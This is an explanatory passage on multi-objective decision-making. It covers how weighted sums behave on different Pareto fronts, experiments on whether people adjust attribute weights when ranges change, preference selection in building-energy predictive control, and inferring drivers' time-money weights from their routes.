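About half of the weights correspond to slopes that this front doesn't have, so they all give solutions at its ends. The rest give solutions spread unevenly along it. By his formula, a step of 0.01 in weight moves c₁ by about 0.035 near one end of the front and by about 0.017 near the other.

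On the hollow front, the weighted sum found only the two ends. The 49 weights below 0.5 lead to c₁ = 1, the 49 above lead to c₁ = 0, and at 0.5 the ends tie. None of the 99 weights can produce the balanced outcome, where both objectives are about 0.56.

Switching to another kind of score doesn't necessarily make the same settings work alike on different fronts. In the same tests, a Chebyshev-type score produced solutions across almost all of the hollow front. Frommann also tried a score built from fuzzy-logic rules, which grade outcomes as desirable, tolerable or undesirable, and steered it with a reference point instead of a weight. With the same rules and sweep of reference values, the solutions clustered near the balanced outcome on the bowed front but spread almost evenly along the hollow one. Frommann distinguishes between whether a method can reach part of a front and how many of its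 settings lead there.

De Weer and colleagues reviewed structural design and found that, despite the old warnings, most Pareto curves in the field still come from weighted sums or from caps on one objective. They then tested the weighted sum on a beam that had to resist two different loads. It produced a cluster of designs at a sharp bend, where the front turns from nearly vertical to nearly horizontal, and left a gap in a hollow. They conclude that adding more weights can't overcome the method's basic limits. However, some of the irregularity in their experiments came from solvers that could get stuck on an inferior design. In one series, a slight change of weight moved the solver from an eight-bar layout to a twelve-bar one, and it later returned to eight bars. On another problem, the weighted sum did best on their overall measure of coverage, although most of its points were bunched around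 a bend.

In 1998, Das and Dennis proposed a remedy called *normal-boundary intersection*, which turns the position reading into an algorithm. It places evenly spaced starting points on the straight line between the individual minima and moves from each one at right angles to the line until it reaches the boundary of what is attainable. In their MIT lecture slides, de Weck and Willcox describe the resulting spread as remarkably even, but add that if the boundary is hollow enough, some of the points may not be Pareto optimal and will need filtering out. De Weer and colleagues got their most even results from a method with much the same geometry.

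Another option is to keep the weighted sum but space the weights unevenly. On the nearly straight job, evenly spaced scrap amounts of 2.5, 5 and 7.5 kg require weights of about 0.524, 0.500 and 0.474. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) automates this kind of correction for two objectives. It estimates how far along the front each weight falls, as a fraction of the front's length, and then chooses weights that divide that length into equal parts. This accounts for the solution moving along the front at varying speed as the weight changes.

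Jiang, Sattigeri and Chen (2026), in *SURFACE*, extend the idea to more objectives and to outcomes that the user doesn't want evenly spread. The user gives every possible outcome a positive number, which is larger where more solutions are wanted. The method then aims for

density of weights ∝ wanted density of outcomes × area of front covered per unit of weights

If a small patch of weights covers twice as much of the front as another patch of the same size, it needs twice as many weights to give the same density of outcomes. If the user also wants outcomes three times as dense there, it needs six times as many.

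The area factor depends on the front, so the method has to estimate it. The method starts with evenly spread weights, solves each problem approximately and fits a smooth surface through the outcomes. It uses this surface to estimate how much of the front each patch of weights covers. It then moves the weights so that each patch accounts for an equal share of the desired distribution, and repeats the process starting from the previous solutions.

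Jiang and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem with three objectives, using the Chebyshev score. At the most distorted setting, the area factor was about 300 times larger for some weights than for others. With evenly spread weights, the worst patch exceeded its fair share of the front by 890 per cent. Their method kept the worst deviation below 79 per cent. When they supplied the exact area factor instead of an estimate, the worst deviation fell to about 3 per cent, so most of the remaining error came from estimating the front's shape.

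They also used weighted sums in simulated decision tasks. In a treasure hunt that trades the value of the treasure against travel time, adjusting the weights reduced the worst deviation from 107 to 25 per cent. With six objectives and 50 solutions, it only fell from 102 to 94 per cent. They acknowledge that the number of weights needed grows rapidly with the number of objectives. Their mathematical analysis of weighted sums assumes that the area factor never drops to zero or grows without limit. It drops to zero at a corner and grows without limit on a straight stretch, and a hollow contains outcomes that no choice of weights can reach.

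In this method, the user specifies a preference over outcomes, which could in principle apply to the next problem too. But the weights are specific to the front that produced them. The three weights that gave 2.5, 5 and 7.5 kg of scrap on the nearly straight job would give about 2.3, 2.5 and 2.8 kg on the bowed one.

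## People asked for weights when the range of outcomes changes

People could offset a change in the range of outcomes by changing their weights. Since the 1970s, psychologists and decision analysts have tested whether they do, mostly with everyday choices such as jobs, flats and cars. Most people change their weights too little or not at all, but how much they change them depends heavily on how the question is worded.

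### How a job that nobody wants can change the choice

Decision analysts often calculate the overall value of an option with the *additive value model*:

U = k₁v₁ + k₂v₂ + …

Each v scores one attribute of the option from 0 (the worst level on offer) to 1 (the best), and each k is the weight on that attribute. This is a weighted sum of normalised objectives, except that the best option has the highest score.

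Suppose someone has three job offers and would give up $500 of salary for an extra day of holiday. The salaries run from $25,000 to $35,000 and the holidays from 10 to 20 days. The salary range is worth $10,000 and the holiday range $5,000, so salary needs twice the weight of holiday. Then a café offers $15,000 and 12 days. This person would never take the café job, but the offer doubles the salary range.

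| Job | Salary | Days of holiday | Score before the café's offer, weights 2 and 1 | Score after it, weights 2 and 1 | Score after it, weights 4 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | $35,000 | 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Museum | $28,000 | 20 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Shop | $25,000 | 15 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Café | $15,000 | 12 | – | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With the old weights, the café's offer puts the museum ahead of the bank, although neither job has changed. An extra $1,000 used to add 0.1 to the salary score and now adds 0.05, so the same weights value a day of holiday at $1,000. With R for the range of each attribute, the exchange rate is

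dollars per day = (k_holiday / R_holiday) / (k_salary / R_salary)

If the salary range doubles, the ratio of the salary weight to the holiday weight must also double to keep this figure at $500. When the weights must add up to 1, the salary weight rises from 0.67 to 0.80, which looks like a smaller change than it is.

The calculation assumes that every dollar is worth the same. If dropping from $25,000 to $15,000 would hurt twice as much as dropping from $35,000 to $25,000, the new range is worth three times the old one, and the ratio should triple. So an experimenter needs to know how people value each level before concluding that they adjusted their weights wrongly.

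### How far people adjust

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, asked 24 psychology students to evaluate five flats and five sites for a natural gas plant. The students scored each option on six attributes, gave the least important attribute a weight of 10 and set the other weights as multiples of it. They were told to take the ranges into account. They then repeated the task with one range changed, for example with the flats' yearly break-ins running from 0 to 15 instead of 0 to 20.

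Twenty students followed the instructions, which gave 40 revised weights to compare with the weights that their own value scores implied. Nineteen had moved in the right direction, 16 in the wrong direction and five not at all. Only one revised weight was correct. However, the required changes were small enough for ordinary inconsistency to hide them, and the errors changed the best option in only three of the 40 cases.

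A further experiment, with 69 students, used a much larger change. The researchers described three cars by heaviness and miles per gallon, and said that the experimenter gave mileage twice the weight of heaviness. They then doubled every mileage figure, so the ratio of the weights should have gone from 2 to 4. When the researchers asked 34 of the students whether the weights should change, 24 said no and five gave exactly the right answer. They told the other students that the weights should change, but two-thirds of the 21 who gave usable answers moved them the wrong way.

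Some of those answers make sense for a driver who thinks about fuel use. Over 100 miles, going from 10 to 30 miles per gallon saves 6.7 gallons, while going from 20 to 60 saves only 3.3, so this driver should halve the ratio. The experimenter's value scores ruled this out by treating equal steps in mileage as equally good, but a student could easily have overlooked that. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt thought the wording might have confused people.

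Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, tested two methods. One asked people directly for ratios of importance, and the other estimated weights by regression. With both methods, the weights changed less than the theory requires, although regression came closer. To measure the shortfall, von Nitzsch and Weber devised an index of range sensitivity, which is 0 if the weights don't change and 1 if they change by the full amount. Someone who should raise a ratio from 2 to 4 but stops at 3 scores 0.5. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports that their index values ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

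*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three ways of asking people for weights in two experiments. *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) describes a job task in which salaries ran from $25,000 to $35,000 and holidays ran either from 10 to 20 days or from 5 to 25 days. In the first method, people assigned importance weights directly, and they gave holidays no more weight when the range doubled. In the second, they gave a *swing weight*, a judgement of how much one whole range is worth compared with another, such as that going from 5 to 25 days is worth a fifth of going from $25,000 to $35,000. In the third, they made a *trade-off* by changing one end of the more important range, for instance by lowering the top salary, until the two ranges mattered equally.

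Applying the published index values to the café example shows what they mean in money.

| Way of asking | Index | Ratio of salary weight to holiday weight after the range doubles | Implied value of a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0 | 2.0 | $1,000 |
| Direct importance, Fischer | 0.12 | 2.2 | $890 |
| Mean in von Nitzsch and Weber | 0.34 | 2.7 | $750 |
| Swing weights, Fischer | 0.62 | 3.2 | $620 |
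| Trade-offs, Fischer | 0.63 to 0.78 | 3.3 to 3.6 | $610 to $560 |
| Full adjustment | 1 | 4.0 | $500 |

The bank job should win as long as a day is worth less than $700, so swing weights and trade-offs would give the right choice here, but direct importance weights would not. Fischer's explanation is that ranges influence people more when a task makes them compare amounts of one attribute with amounts of another. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* later also found that swing and trade-off weights responded to the range significantly more than direct ratios did, and more than weights from the analytic hierarchy process, which compares attributes in pairs. But trade-offs have their own bias, which in Fischer's experiments gave the most important attribute more weight than the other two methods did.

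### What an unchanged weight can mean

These results show that a statement of importance is a poor source for the k in the formula, but not that a person's exchange rate has changed. Someone could say that salary matters twice as much as holiday, and choose the bank job, both before and after the café's offer.

One explanation is that people already have a range in mind. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggest that importance refers to a plausible set of options, such as the jobs a person would normally expect to see, so one odd offer doesn't change it. The weight would then be meaningful only together with that unstated range. Von Nitzsch and Weber tested weights based on an intuitive range and found them no better than the other weights. Monat considers this test unfair because von Nitzsch and Weber never asked people which levels they considered best and worst.

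Another explanation is that people want the position reading. Suppose someone wants salary to count twice as much as holiday in determining where the choice falls between the best salary and the longest holiday. They should keep the same weights when the range changes, and accept the switch to the museum. This explanation doesn't fit Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, because its instructions defined a weight by how bad it would be to lose a tenth of an attribute's score. But when researchers ask only how important each attribute is, an answer that looks like an error on the exchange-rate reading may be what the person meant.

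Researchers can avoid the word "importance" by asking people to rate whole options and then working out the exchange rate from the ratings. Baron and Jane Beattie did this in 1991 and found that the range mostly made no difference to the exchange rate. A stable preference should produce this result, although Monat lists it among the failures to adjust. As Baron puts it, if an extra 50 minutes is worth $20, it should be worth $20 whatever other options are on the list. The evidence is mixed, since a 1994 study by Mellers and Cooke did find range effects in similar tasks, including one with flats at different distances from a campus.

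In his own experiment, Baron asked 53 people about travelling further to save money on a CD player or a television. Both the prices and the possible savings were three times as large for the televisions. People valued saving an hour's travel at about $16 when buying the CD player and $29 when buying the television. Across four such comparisons, the value of an hour rose by a factor of between 1.8 and 2.0. It would have stayed the same if people had used a fixed exchange rate between time and money, and tripled if they had judged savings purely as a share of the price.

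### Asking about swings

In swing weighting, people compare changes across the full range of each attribute. The person imagines a job with the worst level of everything, here a $25,000 salary and 10 days of holiday, and decides which attribute to raise to its best level first. If that is salary, the swing from $25,000 to $35,000 scores 100. The person then scores the swing from 10 to 20 days against it, which should get 50 if each day is worth $500. After the café's offer, the salary swing starts at $15,000, so the holiday swing should score 25.

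This is a direct way to ask for an exchange rate, and Fischer's index of 0.62 is far better than the 0.12 for direct importance, but large changes in range are still a problem. If a price range shrank to a fortieth of its former size and the index stayed at 0.62, which the experiments don't establish for such a large change, the weight ratio would fall to about 40 per cent of its old value instead of the correct 2.5 per cent. In Monat's example, three cars are priced within $200 of each other, and a buyer who normally puts a weight of 0.70 on price should reduce it to 0.18. At an index of 0.62 the weight falls only to 0.51, and the cheapest car wins even though it is no better than its rivals in any other respect and worse in most.

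Monat then tried this with 42 students and staff, using cars that cost $22,900, $23,000 and $23,100. The cheapest was slightly worse than the middle one on fuel economy and style. With swing weights, the cheapest car scored higher than the middle one for six people. It did so for nobody when the same participants gave general importance weights and Monat scored the cars on a *global scale*, which runs from a price that each person considered terrible to one they considered excellent.

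Preferring the cheapest car isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone might rather have the $100 than a little more style. Monat also chose cases where swing weights were likely to perform poorly, and changed the scale and the question together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The weights themselves are better evidence. Among people for whom the two methods disagreed, the median weight on price was 0.36 when they were asked about price in general, on a scale spanning about $10,000. It was still 0.33 when they were asked about a difference of $200. Adjusting all the weights for their ranges would have lowered it to about 0.04. These people seem to have answered the familiar question about price instead of the one about $200.

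Even perfect swing weights apply only to the ranges in the question. When the ranges change, someone has to ask again or convert the old answers. If value rises in a straight line, the conversion multiplies each weight by the new range, divides by the old one and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt cite a 1977 study of nuclear waste sites that converted its weights this way, because the experts had often set them for much wider ranges than the actual sites covered.

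A simpler solution is to keep the scale fixed. If $25,000 still scores 0 and $35,000 still scores 1, the café's salary scores −1, the other jobs keep their scores and the weights stay at 2 and 1. Monat describes a model like this that Bana e Costa and colleagues built in 2008 to evaluate bids for the Portuguese electricity transmission company. They fixed a "good" and a "neutral" level for each attribute, asked for swing weights between those levels and allowed later bids to score below 0 or above 100. Because the scale is fixed, the exchange rate obtained from swing weighting can be reused when the range of outcomes changes.

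Monat's own proposal keeps general importance weights and relies on each person's global scale. But the price that people called terrible for a family car ranged from $22,000 to $60,000. Two buyers with the same exchange rate but such different scales would need very different weights, and nothing in the procedure ensures that they give them. Monat speculates that people allow for their own scales without noticing, but says this still needs testing.

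Baron prefers to show people the contradiction. Someone who gives weights of 2 and 1 both before and after the café's offer has valued a day at $500 and then at $1,000, and an interviewer can ask which figure is right. In a 1999 study of health judgements, Baron and colleagues found that people had no serious objection to such checks, and that different ways of measuring their preferences were more likely to give consistent results afterwards.

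### Preference functions instead of raw outcomes

All of these methods assume that people can express what they want by weighting outcomes. *Monetisation and Cost Function Scalarisation Cannot Guarantee Valid Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (Wolfert, 2026) argues that this is the wrong starting point. Cost, duration and emissions are facts about a design, while a preference is how a particular person values those facts. A price of €100 per tonne of carbon dioxide depends partly on whose losses count, how much those people can pay and how far ahead the analysis looks, so it doesn't follow from the physics of emissions. An optimiser that uses this price applies a value judgement that perhaps nobody has checked.

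Wolfert argues that normalisation doesn't solve this, because a tenth of the range of cost may not matter as much as a tenth of the range of safety. One weight also can't represent people who want opposite things. In his example, an operations team wants a longer project to leave some margin and a commercial team wants a shorter one to bring in revenue sooner, but a single cost per day replaces both views.

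In Wolfert's alternative, each person has a *preference function* for each outcome, and the function scores every level of that outcome from 0 (least preferred) to 100 (most preferred). The method first excludes any design that scores below someone's minimum acceptable level, so a large gain for one person can't compensate for an unacceptable result for another. It then converts the scores to a common scale, takes a weighted average across people and outcomes, and picks the feasible design with the highest result.

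This might matter when someone prefers a target. Suppose a project can cost anything from €1 million to €2 million and take anything from 30 to 50 weeks, in any combination. The client wants it finished in exactly 40 weeks, as cheaply as possible. No weighted sum of cost and duration singles out 40 weeks, because the best-scoring length is 30 weeks if shorter counts as better and 50 if longer does, and all lengths tie if duration has no weight.

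This is a numerical version of one of six artificial problems in *Ordering Is Not Deciding* (Özer and Wolfert, 2026). Özer and Wolfert constructed the Pareto front for every combination of minimising and maximising two outcomes, and in three of the six problems the most preferred option was on none of the fronts. In one of these three, two people disagreed about an outcome for which neither had a target. One wanted more of it, with diminishing returns, and the other wanted less and disliked each further increase more than the last. Their combined preference peaked at an intermediate value. Özer and Wolfert don't claim that the six problems show how often this happens in practice.

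The simplest reply is that the client minimised the wrong thing. If the objective is the number of weeks away from 40, a weighted sum with positive weights finds the €1 million, 40-week project. The additive value model has always allowed this, because each v can rise, level off or peak. A Pareto front based on each person's preference scores would also keep the best option, since a weighted sum with positive weights never selects a dominated one. The argument is therefore a case against weighting raw outcomes that don't represent what people want, but not against weighted sums in general. Timp and colleagues, in the third preprint making this case, accept that a weighted sum may be adequate when people simply want as little as possible of a physical quantity. In their tests, the preference-based method had a much smaller advantage when the stakeholders' preferences agreed.

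Wolfert's method also ends in a weighted sum, but of z-scores, which depend on the options being compared. With straight-line preferences and weights of 2 and 1, z-scores put the bank job ahead when there are three offers. Adding the café's offer almost doubles the spread of salaries, and the museum moves ahead, as it did with range scaling. Someone who firmly values a day at $500 would again have to change the weights after an irrelevant offer. Wolfert holds that preferences depend on context, so he could accept the switch as a real change of preference. For a person whose preference hasn't changed, fixing the centre and spread of each scale in advance would keep the bank job ahead.

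## A building energy controller that chooses a trade-off every quarter of an hour

An interviewer can ask a job-seeker to reconsider their weights when a new offer arrives, but an automatic controller may have to handle new ranges every few minutes with nobody to ask. One example is the controller of an office building with a battery, solar panels, gas heating, air conditioning and a small plant that produces both heat and electricity. It sets the power of each device and how much electricity to buy or sell. It should keep the energy bill low and the rooms close to a chosen temperature.

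*Model predictive control* makes such decisions by using a model of the building to predict how the temperature and the battery's charge will respond to the controller's actions. The controller finds the sequence of actions with the lowest cost over a fixed period ahead, called the horizon, but carries out only the first action. Then it measures the actual state, moves the horizon forward by one step and plans again. Engineers also call this receding horizon control (Bemporad and Muñoz de la Peña, *Multiobjective model predictive control*, 2009).

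With several objectives, each step is a new optimisation problem with its own Pareto front, and the fronts can differ greatly. Some business customers pay a charge based on their highest draw from the grid, and Schmitt (2022) notes in *Multi-Objective Building Energy Management Optimization with Model Predictive Control* that the possible charge can range from nothing to over €20,000. He objects to fixed weights because the trade-off they produce varies with such conditions.

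On the exchange-rate reading, a certain amount of discomfort is worth a fixed number of euros, so the rooms should drift further from the chosen temperature when energy is expensive. On the position reading, somebody has to pick a point from every new front, which in a building could mean making a choice roughly every 15 minutes.

### Choosing from a shortened front

Schmitt, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Incorporating Human Preferences in Decision Making for Dynamic Multi-Objective Optimization*, automate that decision. Their method first approximates the front with a variant of normal-boundary intersection. With three objectives, the original version searches at right angles to the triangle whose corners are the individual minima. If two objectives stop conflicting for a while, two corners almost coincide, and the triangle may become too narrow for the search to find more than a few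 usable solutions. The variant lays an evenly spaced grid through the midpoint between the two individual minima that are farthest apart, and searches from this grid towards the utopia point.

The method rescales each objective by its range on the current front and then removes the extreme solutions. Let S be the sum of a solution's rescaled objectives, S_min the lowest such sum on the front, and S_far the sum for the solution farthest from the utopia point. A solution stays if

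S_far − S ≥ r × (S_far − S_min)

Schmitt and colleagues derive this rule from distances to a plane, and they call the remaining solutions the *knee region*. The designer chooses r between 0 and 1. At r = 1, only the solution with the lowest sum remains (barring ties), so the user's preference has no effect. Lower values leave more of the front to choose from. The building simulations mostly used 0.85.

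Only now does the preference come in, for example 50–20–30 for three objectives. These numbers set the tilt of a second plane, and the method picks the solution where this plane touches the knee region with no other solution below it. If **p** is the list of preferences, **J*** the chosen solution's rescaled objectives and **J** those of any other solution in the region, the condition is

**p** · (**J** − **J***) ≥ 0, which is the same as **p** · **J*** ≤ **p** · **J**

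The chosen solution therefore has the lowest weighted sum in the region, with the preferences as weights. Schmitt argues that solving an ordinary weighted sum with the same weights would not be equivalent, because it could return the extreme solutions that the knee region excludes. His method can also use a front from any source.

On the workshop's ordinary job, with r at 0.85, the knee region runs from *t* = 0.31 to *t* = 0.69. A 60–40 preference for saving scrap gives *t* = 0.60, exactly as the normalised weighted sum does. A 75–25 preference would give 0.75, which is outside the region, so the method stops at 0.69, as it does for a 100–0 preference. The knee region therefore has the same effect on this job as capping the weights at about 69–31. On the nearly straight front from the workshop's other jobs, the cap is about 52–48, so most preferences select one end of the region or the other.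 Different preferences can also select the same solution in the middle of the region if the front has a sharp corner there, because a corner is optimal for many weights.

The method works only if the front bows towards the utopia point. On Frommann's hollow front, every solution between the ends has a higher sum than the ends, so the knee region would contain only the two ends, which it was supposed to exclude. Schmitt reports that the fronts in his two-objective building simulations were all convex, so this problem did not arise.

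Errors in the ends of the front are harder to avoid. Schmitt and colleagues tested their effect on an artificial front whose two objectives had very different magnitudes. They cut off part of the front so that the method underestimated the worst value of one objective, then repeated the test with lower and lower estimates. Each time, the knee region and the selected solution moved further along the front. The same would happen on the workshop's large job if the search missed every solution with more than 1 kg of scrap. Scrap would appear to range over 1 kg instead of 4, and machine time over 0.75 hours instead of 1. Equal preferences would then lead to a solution with 0.25 kg of scrap and 0.56 hours of machine time, instead of 1 kg and 0.25 hours. Schmitt and colleagues point out that other selection methods that normalise by the observed range share this weakness, and they suggest fixed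 scaling values where the ends are unreliable.

### Preferences and costs over a month

Good compromises at each step may not add up to a good compromise over a month, so Schmitt and colleagues simulated whole runs and compared their method with a simpler one that sorts the solutions and cuts the worst. For a preference of 20–70–10, the simpler method discards the worst 70 per cent of solutions on the second objective, then the worst 20 per cent of the remainder on the first, and then takes the solution just better than the worst 10 per cent on the third. With two objectives, it picks the solution at the stated percentage along the list, which is the position reading taken literally. The researchers also tried the simpler method within the knee region.

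Their first example was a "rocket car", a simulated vehicle that accelerates in two dimensions to reach a target. The objectives were to stay close to the target and to use little energy. They varied the preference from one extreme to the other and measured how far each cost exceeded its lowest achievable value. With sorting and cutting, the position cost reached 1,247, and the energy cost rose at one setting where it should have fallen. Restricting the choice to the knee region limited the position cost to 230, but the costs still changed in uneven jumps. They changed more smoothly with the full method.

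The building simulations covered July 2018 in 1,440 half-hour steps, with real electricity prices and outdoor temperatures. The comfort cost was the squared deviation from the chosen temperature. With money and comfort as the only objectives, sorting and cutting pushed the comfort cost above 4,000 at the settings that most favoured saving money. Inside the knee region, it stayed at about 100 or less.

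Whether that is an improvement depends on what the user meant. With the full method, preferences of 80–20, 90–10 and 100–0 in favour of money all gave the same result. This protects someone who chose 100–0 without foreseeing the resulting temperatures, but it overrides the choice of someone who wanted the lowest possible bill, perhaps because the building was empty.

The difference between the methods was bigger with a third objective, limiting battery wear. The table shows Schmitt's results as the preference for saving money rises and the other two preferences stay fixed. All costs are again above the lowest achievable value.

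| Preference on money, comfort, battery | Sorting and cutting: money, comfort, battery costs | Full method: money, comfort, battery costs |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 100, 50 | 2,543, 2, 34 | 1,835, 13, 10 |
| 50, 100, 50 | 1,233, 87, 298 | 1,639, 25, 9 |
| 75, 100, 50 | 1,407, 57, 286 | 1,434, 39, 12 |
| 100, 100, 50 | 974, 252, 388 | 1,329, 52, 13 |

With the full method, the monetary cost fell with each increase in the preference for saving money, while the comfort cost rose. With sorting and cutting, the monetary cost fell by half, then rose, then fell again, partly because the preferences also determine the order of the cuts. The knee region alone didn't fix this, although it reduced the highest battery cost in any run from 388 to 86. The full method reduced it to 13, but the battery cost still did not always follow the preferences. Schmitt attributes this to the battery's small influence on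 the building.

Sorting and cutting is an easy method to beat, though. A normalised weighted sum over the whole front would have been a more informative comparison, because the full method also ends in a weighted sum. The published monthly runs don't include one, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from shortening the front and how much from weighting. The full method is still fast enough for a building. With three objectives, it solved 378 optimisation problems per step, and the whole month took about two and a half hours on one processor core, or roughly six seconds per step. A faster system might need a method that finds a single solution without computing the whole front.

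### A year with fixed weights

Schmitt compared fixed weights with other automatic selection rules in simulations of all of 2018, with money and comfort as the objectives. One rule picked the solution closest to the utopia point after normalisation. To find a knee, another picked the solution that formed the sharpest angle with the two ends of the front. He ran each rule with two kinds of scaling, dividing each objective either by its range on the current front or by a constant, its average range over a year of simulation.

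| Selection at each step, at market electricity prices | Monetary cost for the year (€) | Comfort cost for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, 0.50 on money and 0.50 on comfort | 209,709 | 4,933 |
| Fixed weights, 0.14 and 0.86 | 216,148 | 439 |
| Closest to utopia, current range | 215,593 | 1,282 |
| Closest to utopia, constant scaling | 214,209 | 1,111 |
| Sharpest angle, current range | 217,274 | 882 |

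Fixed weights of 0.14 and 0.86 beat the sharpest-angle rule with current ranges on both totals. When the rule was to stay closest to the utopia point, constant scaling also beat current ranges on both totals. These results agree with the workshop example, where choosing a separate compromise for each of the two jobs wasted resources overall.

Because the monetary cost is in euros, the weights set an exchange rate between comfort and money. A unit of comfort cost counts as €1 under equal weights and as about €6.14 under weights of 0.14 and 0.86. When each run's comfort cost is converted at €1 per unit and added to its bill, equal weights give the lowest total, about €214,600. At €6.14 per unit, the weights of 0.14 and 0.86 give the lowest total, about €2,200 below the next best setting. Someone who knew what comfort was worth to them would therefore have done best with the fixed weights that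 matched that value.

This result comes from simulations and may not hold for other buildings. In the workshop, the choice for one job didn't affect the options for the next, but here each choice does, because it changes the battery's charge and the temperature of the rooms. The controller also plans only as far as its horizon. Peak charges are a further problem because they depend on the highest draw from the grid, not on a sum over steps. In Schmitt's runs with an industrial tariff that included peak charges, equal fixed weights did about €30 worse than the closest-to-utopia rule with constant scaling, measured at the weights' own exchange rate.

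In the same runs, the building's own demand forced a peak draw of 384.6 kW on 23 January. With current-range scaling, the closest-to-utopia rule let the peak rise to 394.62 kW on 23 June, which added €875.35 to the bill. A possible new peak charge widens the range of costs on that step's front, so dividing by the range gives each euro less weight just when a lot of money is at stake. Constant scaling avoided the new peak.

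Schmitt objects that nobody could have chosen the weights of 0.14 and 0.86 in advance, because he obtained them by averaging the weights implied by a year of closest-to-utopia choices. The objection is fair for someone who wants a balanced position and has no exchange rate in mind. But he also suggests using such averages after a simulation, which would turn a year of separate compromises into one reusable exchange rate.

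### Changing the weights on purpose

Some controllers use different weights in different conditions because their designers want different trade-offs. *Multiobjective Optimization of Control Trajectories for the Guidance of a Rail-bound Vehicle* (Geisler, Witting and colleagues, 2008) describes such a design for RailCab, a small autonomous rail vehicle with steerable axles. Its wheels have some room to move sideways between the rails. The controller can keep them close to the centre of the track for safety, smooth out sideways acceleration for comfort, or steer gently to save energy.

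Computing a Pareto front on board would take too long, so the engineers compute one beforehand. They pick solutions that suit particular conditions, such as dry rails, wet rails or different crosswinds, and work out the weights that lead to each one, which is possible because the objectives are convex. The vehicle stores these weights, and its controller solves only one weighted-sum problem at a time, using the set for the current conditions.

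The engineers treat the weights as a position on the precomputed front when they pick a point, but the vehicle then applies the weights as exchange rates. On a more buckled stretch of track, the wet-rail weights may produce a different balance of safety and comfort from the one the engineers picked. Geisler and colleagues report only preliminary simulations and leave open how the controller should decide which set of weights to use.

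Bemporad and Muñoz de la Peña allow the weights to change continuously. The designer supplies target weights that can depend on the time and the state of the system. For example, control effort might count for little when the system is far from its desired state, so that the controller responds quickly, and for more when the system is close to it, so that the controller reacts less to measurement noise. The designer intends the exchange rate to differ between these two situations.

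But changing weights freely can make a controller unstable. A common way to prove stability is to show that the score of the best plan keeps falling until the system reaches its target. If the weights change, the score can rise even though the system has moved closer to its target, and the proof no longer works. Bemporad and Muñoz de la Peña therefore require the best new plan to score no worse than the unused part of the previous plan, extended by one step and scored with the previous weights. Among the weights that meet this condition, they use those nearest to the desired weights. Keeping the previous weights always meets the condition, so the controller always has a permissible choice.

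They prove that the system then settles at its target, whatever weights the designer supplies and however often these change. The proof covers linear systems with convex objectives and requires a single backup control rule that meets a stability condition for every objective at once, which they consider their most restrictive assumption. To keep the system stable, the controller may use weights that differ from the ones the designer supplied.

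Someone still has to decide what the weights should be, whether they are fixed, stored or variable. *Considering multiple objectives in model predictive control for building energy systems* (2025), another case study with automatic selection, stresses the importance of the choice of cost functions. In *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025) propose learning the controller's objective from people's preferences because complex trade-offs are difficult to balance by hand.

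## Inferring drivers' weights from the routes they took

Drivers rarely know their weights as numbers, but their routes give evidence of them. Researchers can take a route that someone drove and find the weights that would have made it the best one available. This is an example of *inverse optimisation*, which works backwards from a decision to the objective behind it. The result is usually a range of weights, and its width depends on the alternative routes as well as on the driver.

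### One inequality for each rejected route

Suppose a driver can take a toll motorway for €10, a free road that is 10 minutes slower, or a middle route that is 2 minutes slower than the motorway and costs €2. In extra minutes and euros, the routes are (0, 10), (10, 0) and (2, 2). Let w be the weight on minutes and 1 − w the weight on euros. The driver takes the middle route, which scores 2 at every weight. If the driver minimises a weighted sum, neither rejected route can have a lower score:

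2 ≤ 10(1 − w), so w ≤ 0.8

2 ≤ 10w, so w ≥ 0.2

The choice fits every weight from 0.2 to 0.8, the same range as for the workshop's middle setting. Since w/(1 − w) is the value of a minute in euros, the driver might value a minute at anything from 25 cents to €4.

Every rejected route gives an inequality of this kind:

w × (minutes taken − minutes rejected) + (1 − w) × (euros paid − euros rejected) ≤ 0

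The *consistent weight set* contains all the weights that satisfy every inequality. With two costs it is an interval, with three it is a polygon, and with more it is a polyhedron. It never has gaps or hollows, because if two sets of weights satisfy a linear inequality, any blend of them does too.

More trips add more inequalities.

| Trip | Routes available (extra minutes, euros) | Route taken | Weights on time that fit this trip | Weights that fit all trips so far |
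|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 10), (2, 2), (10, 0) | (2, 2) | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| 2 | (0, 10), (4, 4), (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| 3 | (0, 10), (4, 4), (10, 0) | (0, 10) | 0.6 to 1 | none |

On the second trip, the free road has to score no worse than the middle route, so 10w ≤ 4. The comparison with the motorway only requires w ≤ 0.5, which adds no further restriction. After two trips, the driver's value for a minute is between €0.25 and €0.67. On the third trip, the driver pays for the motorway, which requires 10(1 − w) ≤ 4 and a value of at least €1.50 a minute, so no single weight explains all three choices.

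Watching the driver repeat the first trip would not have narrowed the range. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2026) proves this for linear problems with a unique best decision. Repeated observations can still help establish what the decision was if the records are noisy. A new trip narrows the range only if two of its routes tie at a weight inside it. After the second trip, for example, a choice between a €3 toll and a free road that is 7 minutes slower would split the remaining range at 0.3. A driver who paid the toll would have a weight of at least 0.3.

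Software often returns one set of weights anyway. Ahmadi and colleagues list several ways to choose it, such as taking a central point or the one closest to a reference point. After the first trip, the midpoint is 0.5, which corresponds to valuing a minute at exactly €1, but a driver with a weight of 0.25 would have taken the same route. The midpoint is 0.5 only because the two rejected routes mirror each other.

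### Dividing the weights among the routes

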